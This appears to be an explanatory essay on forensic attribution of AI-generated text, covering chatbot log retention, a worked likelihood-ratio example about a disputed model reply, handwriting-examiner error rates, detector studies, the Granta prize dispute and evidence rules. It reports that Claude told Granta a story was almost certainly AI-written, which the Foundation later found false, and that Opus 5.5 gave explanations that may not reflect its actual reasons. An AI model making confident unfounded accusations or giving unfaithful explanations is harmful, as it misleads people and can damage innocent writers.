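Each side in the lawsuit has records that the other wants. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind the complaint's examples. The prompts matter because if a model continues an article after being given the first half, that shows it memorized the text, but not that ordinary readers were getting the newspaper for free.

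### The cost of keeping everything

Deleting nothing is the easiest way to have a complete log, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, objected that keeping this data indefinitely would break the company's privacy commitments to its users. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much in the first place.

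Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because details such as a rare disease and a small town can still identify someone. Removing enough detail to prevent this can also remove the evidence, as the 19 billion redactions did.

Signed records can reduce the need to store private conversations. The bank could give every customer a signed copy of the chat and delete its own after thirty days. A customer who later claims a refund would still have proof, and the bank would no longer have a large archive to protect. This wouldn't help a school, since a student who denies using a chatbot won't produce the signed copy. To catch that student, the provider would have to keep everyone's conversations.

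A provider can also make its log harder to falsify without showing it to anyone. Each day it could hash every conversation, adding a random number to each so that nobody could identify a short conversation by hashing guesses, and deposit the hashes with an outside archive. If the provider later changed a conversation, its hash would no longer match the deposited one. If the provider deleted a conversation, the hash would remain, and a user who had saved the text and the random number could prove their copy was accurate. But the archive could not recover the words from the hash. In a case like the Times's, the hashes would show how many conversations were missing but not whether any of them contained a newspaper article.

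## What may an examiner conclude about a disputed text?

Many disputed texts have no signed record or matching log entry, so an examiner has to combine several weaker pieces of evidence, as in the following hypothetical case.

A man posts a screenshot in which Aster 4, a model made by Halden, answers a question about dental work. The reply, about 120 tokens long, tells him to stop taking his blood thinner for a week before having a tooth out, advice that could lead to a stroke. Halden says Aster 4 never gave it.

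Aster 4 may have written the reply exactly as shown, or it may have written a safe reply that somebody then edited. Another model may have written it, or a person may have. (For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the possibility that an earlier message told Aster to give bad advice.)

### Weighing each item

A screenshot can have the right font, layout and model name, but anyone who can edit a web page can produce those. Photocopies once posed a similar problem. Shell described how a forger could attach a genuine signature to a false promissory note, photocopy the result and claim to have lost the original.

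The examiner next runs a style detector, which returns "Halden". In tests, it returned "Halden" five times as often for Aster's replies as for replies from other well-known models, and twenty times as often as for text by people imitating a chatbot. A second detector with the same test results also returns "Halden". Neither detector can distinguish an unedited reply from one with a word or two changed, because such small edits hardly affect the style.

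Halden watermarks Aster's text. Its detector catches 30% of marked replies this short, with a false alarm rate of 1%, and finds no watermark here. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.99, or 0.71. Halden also searches its log for similar wording and finds no match, but it deletes chats after thirty days, and the screenshot has no date. The examiner estimates a 60% chance that a genuine reply would already have been deleted, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6.

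Finally, the examiner notices that the advice to stop the drug conflicts with a later sentence in the reply, which is that the dentist can control any extra bleeding with stitches. That is a reason to keep taking the drug. Somebody who changed "keep taking" to "stop taking" could easily have left that sentence in. If 10% of edited replies and 2% of other texts contain such a mismatch, the likelihood ratio for an unedited reply against an edited one is 0.2.

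All the ratios in this table are invented. Each compares "Aster 4 wrote it as shown" with one rival account.

| Evidence | Against another model | Against a person | Against an edited reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screenshot looks right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first detector answers "Halden" | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| The second detector answers "Halden" | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| No watermark found | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
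| No match in the log | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The advice and the next sentence don't fit | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| All items multiplied | 10.6 | 170 | 0.2 |

To turn these ratios into probabilities, we need starting odds. If each of the four accounts began at 25%, the probability that Aster 4 wrote the reply as shown is

1 / (1 + 1/10.6 + 1/170 + 1/0.2) ≈ 0.16

An edited reply comes out at 82%. So the evidence that Halden's model was involved looks very good, but the evidence that it gave the dangerous advice is poor.

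### What if the detectors share a mistake?

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent. But the two detectors may have learned Aster's style from the same web pages. If so, a text that misleads one will probably mislead the other, as happened with the three reports on the Hitler diaries. Suppose that when the first detector's result is "Halden", the second gives the same result 99% of the time if Aster wrote the text and 90% of the time if it didn't. The second detector's ratio is then only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1.

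The first detector's ratio may be wrong too, because it came from tests on well-known models. If the real source is an open-weight model that writes like Aster but was too new to be on any list when the examiner ran those tests, the ratio against it might also be about 1.1, roughly the figure for telling Claude from Kimi K3.

| Calculation | Aster, as shown | Aster, then edited | Another model | A person | Aster involved at all |
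|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items independent | 16% | 82% | 2% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Second detector mostly repeats the first | 15% | 77% | 7% | 2% | 92% |
| The other model also writes like Aster | 12% | 62% | 24% | 1% | 74% |

The chance that Halden's model had nothing to do with the text has risen from about 2% to about 26%, though the findings are the same. Handwriting examiners face a similar difficulty when the alternative to a known suspect is "someone else". One way to calculate the ratio, according to CSAFE, is to use a database of handwriting from a relevant population, but for AI models that population changes every few months.

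The watermark test and the log search aren't independent either, because Halden ran both. Together they give a ratio of 0.42 against Aster. If there is a 20% chance that Halden would report finding nothing regardless of the truth, the ratio rises to about 0.54, which makes the two results weaker evidence. A neutral expert with access to both systems could remove the doubt about Halden's reports.

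The starting odds matter just as much. Someone who thinks genuine dangerous replies are ten times as common as doctored ones would end up judging this reply twice as likely to be unedited as edited. The examiner could ask Aster 4 the same question a thousand times to see how often it gives this advice, but even a rare failure can produce a genuine screenshot. If the advice appears once in a thousand replies and 200,000 people have asked, about 200 of them got it, and people mostly post the replies that shock them.

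### What the report could say

The examiner should report the ratios and leave the starting odds to the court. The wording could be:

| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| Developer | "Our findings are about 7 times as probable if a Halden model produced this text, edited or not, as if another model we tested did. They barely distinguish Halden's models from one that writes like them." |
| Family | "No conclusion. We had no test that separates Aster from Halden's other models." |
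| Version | "No conclusion. Anyone could have typed the label 'Aster 4'. We found nothing that rules that version out." |
| Conversation | "We found no independent record of this conversation. Our findings are about 5 times as probable if somebody edited a reply as if Aster 4 wrote it as shown." |

The report should state the two assumptions behind the figure of 7. One is that the second detector mostly repeats the first. The other is that, if a Halden model was involved, an edited reply and an unedited one were equally likely beforehand.

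"No conclusion" is a normal result in document examination. According to NIST, examiners report it, and give the reason, when a document's quality is too poor for examination. Examiners who try to trace a text to an AI model will probably have to report it more often, especially when asked which version of the model produced the text.

### How often are handwriting examiners wrong?

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) surveyed 86 handwriting examiners, and 76 did not use likelihood ratios or other probabilities in their conclusions. About half used a nine-level verbal scale.

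The survey was part of the largest study yet of these examiners' accuracy. The researchers assigned each examiner 100 comparisons over about ten months. Each comparison had one questioned sample, usually half a page long, and up to five samples from a known writer. In 44 of the 100, the same person had written everything, but the examiners didn't know the proportion. For the other 56, the researchers chose writers with similar handwriting, including ten pairs of twins. They also left out easy comparisons.

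The examiners gave 6,576 answers on a five-level scale, not counting repeats. Dividing the first column by the second gives a likelihood ratio for each answer:

| Examiner's answer | Same writer | Different writers | Ratio for the same writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by this person | 54.0% | 3.1% | 17 |
| Probably written by this person | 34.3% | 4.8% | 7 |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% | 0.6 |
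| Probably not written by this person | 2.1% | 47.8% | 1/23 |
| Not written by this person | 1.1% | 29.6% | 1/27 |

A definite "written by this person" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 17 on these fairly hard comparisons, far lower than most people would probably assume. "Probably not" was nearly as strong evidence against authorship as a definite "not".

The headline error rate is disputed. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the 3.1% treats inconclusive answers as correct and leaves out wrong answers of "probably". His method gave 8.2%, or 9.1% for the examiners who finished every comparison. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that no single rate can describe the results and that, contrary to his suggestion, examiners had not been free to skip comparisons. They also corrected his 8.2%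 to 9.3%. The FBI Laboratory paid for the study, and several of its authors work there, but they published enough detail for a critic to recalculate the rate. Calculating a separate ratio for each answer avoids most of this argument, because the evidential weight of "probably" is then measured separately.

The errors also clustered. Examiners wrongly answered "written" for 8.7% of the comparisons between twins and 2.5% of the others. For one pair of twins, 13 of 48 examiners made this mistake. If errors were independent at 3.1%, two examiners would both make it in about 0.1% of comparisons. For that pair of twins, the figure is about 7%. A second opinion therefore helps least with the documents that the first examiner is most likely to get wrong.

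Confidence did not prevent errors. Including repeats, examiners wrongly identified that twin 23 times, and in 19 of those cases they rated the comparison "easy" or "very easy". Examiners with less formal training gave definite answers more often than the rest (60% of the time versus 35%) and made more errors.

The study doesn't show how often examiners would catch Kujau. It included no signatures, and nobody had asked the writers to disguise their handwriting.

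### Which tests exist for models?

The closest equivalents for models are the studies of style detectors by Desai and colleagues and by Ko and colleagues. Both used texts of known origin and reported errors in detail. On the simpler question of whether a person or a model wrote a text, Desai and colleagues compared ten models on 36,427 documents, more than five times the number of answers in the handwriting study.

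But these are tests of software on clean samples. No study appears to have tested practicing examiners on a realistic mixture of disputed replies while allowing them to answer "no conclusion". Such a mixture would include edited replies, deliberate imitations and texts from unlisted models. Without such a study, nobody can say how often the Halden report's wording would mislead a court. The ratio of 0.2 for the mismatched sentence is the weakest figure, because nobody has measured how often edited replies contain such a sentence.

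### Keeping the story away from the examiner

An examiner who knows what the client hopes to find may see it in the evidence. NIST recommends that examiners decide whether a questioned document is good enough to use, ideally before they see the known writing or learn the context of the case. It also has them check whether the known samples all seem to come from one writer. That check might have kept Hilton from his mistake, since he noticed the two kinds of A in his "Hitler" samples but explained them away. An examiner who doesn't know a script well enough should consult someone who does, or stop.

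Software can pick up irrelevant context too. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, a coding tool quoted its user's email address while identifying the author of a text that user had written. The researchers then switched to an interface that gave the model no account information.

A date in the text can also influence the explanation a model gives for its verdict. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it was from before 2022. When it used this argument on texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. Yet when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of its verdicts on either prose or ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt again. Opus 5.5 may therefore have given the same verdicts without the date, so a lawyer who rebuts the argument about the date may not have addressed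 the actual reason for the verdict.

In the Halden case, someone other than the examiner should remove the name "Aster 4" from the reply, keep Halden's denial out of the prompt, and mix the reply with others of known origin. If a detector labels most of these replies "Halden", that label is very weak evidence that the disputed reply came from Halden.

### When Granta asked Claude

The Granta dispute began in May 2026, when the magazine published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to Scroll.in, the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi then pointed to passages he thought typical of ChatGPT in "The Serpent in the Grove", by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. Nazir insisted that the story was his own work.

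Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), said that the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also picked out two passages that didn't fit the pattern and suggested that, if the story had a human core, it was in those passages. Rausing thought people might never know the truth, and acknowledged that Claude's criticism might reflect AI bias.

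Granta had no error rate for Claude's answers to this question about this kind of fiction. That is a stronger objection than the one in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), which called using an AI to detect AI a classic case of "himself to himself", a phrase from the calypso singer The Mighty Spoiler. A model could be good at recognizing models' prose. Claude's wording was also vague, because a writer who asks a chatbot for a synonym has not worked "unaided", but few people would say that the chatbot wrote the story.

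In May, the director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said that giving unpublished stories to an AI checker would raise problems of consent and ownership (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). The Foundation then interviewed the regional winners about their work and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On June 22, the Foundation announced that it was satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*).

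Drafts are evidence of a text's provenance and can be much better evidence than style. They are not conclusive, since a person could ask a model for several drafts or change a computer's clock. The Foundation also had a reputation to protect, and its announcement doesn't describe the drafts. But someone who invented a writing history would have to answer detailed questions about it convincingly, and nobody has published evidence that Nazir's was invented.

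In December Desai and colleagues defended the magazine, writing that "Granta was not naive, but just a few months early". They argue that models have become very good at telling AI writing from human writing. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The best models hardly ever mistook human writing for AI writing. One of the authors works for Pangram, which sells a detector, but the finding that general-purpose models can match Pangram's product does little to help sell it.

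Their results make it reasonable to consult a current model, by a tested method, as one part of an inquiry, but they don't show that Claude was right in May. The phrase "a few months early" implies that the older models were less reliable. Granta's question was also much simpler than the researchers' prompt, which asked for observations and quotations before a verdict and treated ideas and prose separately. If the Foundation's conclusion is correct, Claude's verdict was a false accusation. One such error is compatible with a very low error rate, but it would still have been serious for the writer.

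A detector's average error rate also doesn't establish how accurate it is on Caribbean literary fiction. The prize had more than 7,800 entries. If a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of human stories, screening every entry would produce about one false accusation. At 0.5%, which may be closer to the rate on recent writing, it would produce about 39.

### What would a court admit?

Suppose the man in the invented case stops his medicine, has a stroke and sues Halden in a US federal court. To authenticate the screenshot under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, he needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what he says it is. His own testimony that he saw the reply would usually be enough. Even if the screenshot is admitted, the jury would still decide whether to believe him.

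Halden would do better to point to the mismatched sentence than to show the jury how easily anyone can edit a web page. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a similar demonstration with text messages because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case.

Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert on style or watermarks must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* explains that, under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges may consider whether anyone has tested the method, its error rate, and whether other scientists accept it. A detector tested on full-length stories from well-known models might not meet this standard when used on a 120-token reply from an unknown model.

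Even if no expert testifies, a friend of the man could tell the jury, "I asked Claude, and it said that Aster wrote this." According to Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin argues that no US rule squarely prevents such testimony. Bellin would treat the chatbot's answer as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said, but the man could still present Aster's advice because he wouldn't be offering it as true.

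The proposed Rule 707 would close the gap differently, by applying the tests of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. After public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the proposal in May but didn't send it forward. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reached its result. In its explanatory note, the committee tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether outsiders can test it, and whether its output is reproducible. These are sensible questions to ask about any model detector, and Granta could have answered few of them.

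Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that it was more than three years away at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. A party challenging an item would first have to produce actual evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft would probably not help Halden if somebody changed the reply by hand, because it covers only fabrication by AI.

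*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which a court could require a party who relies on acknowledged AI output to identify the system, its training data and its prompts. If a court found that material was undisclosed AI content, it would presume the material inadmissible. Lawyers could keep their prompts private, but the judge could then refuse the evidence. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the drafting committee, gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's lack of productivity. The questions "Did an AI write this?" and "Did Halden's model write this?" could differ in the same way, so an examiner who consults a model should give the court the exact question as well as the answer.
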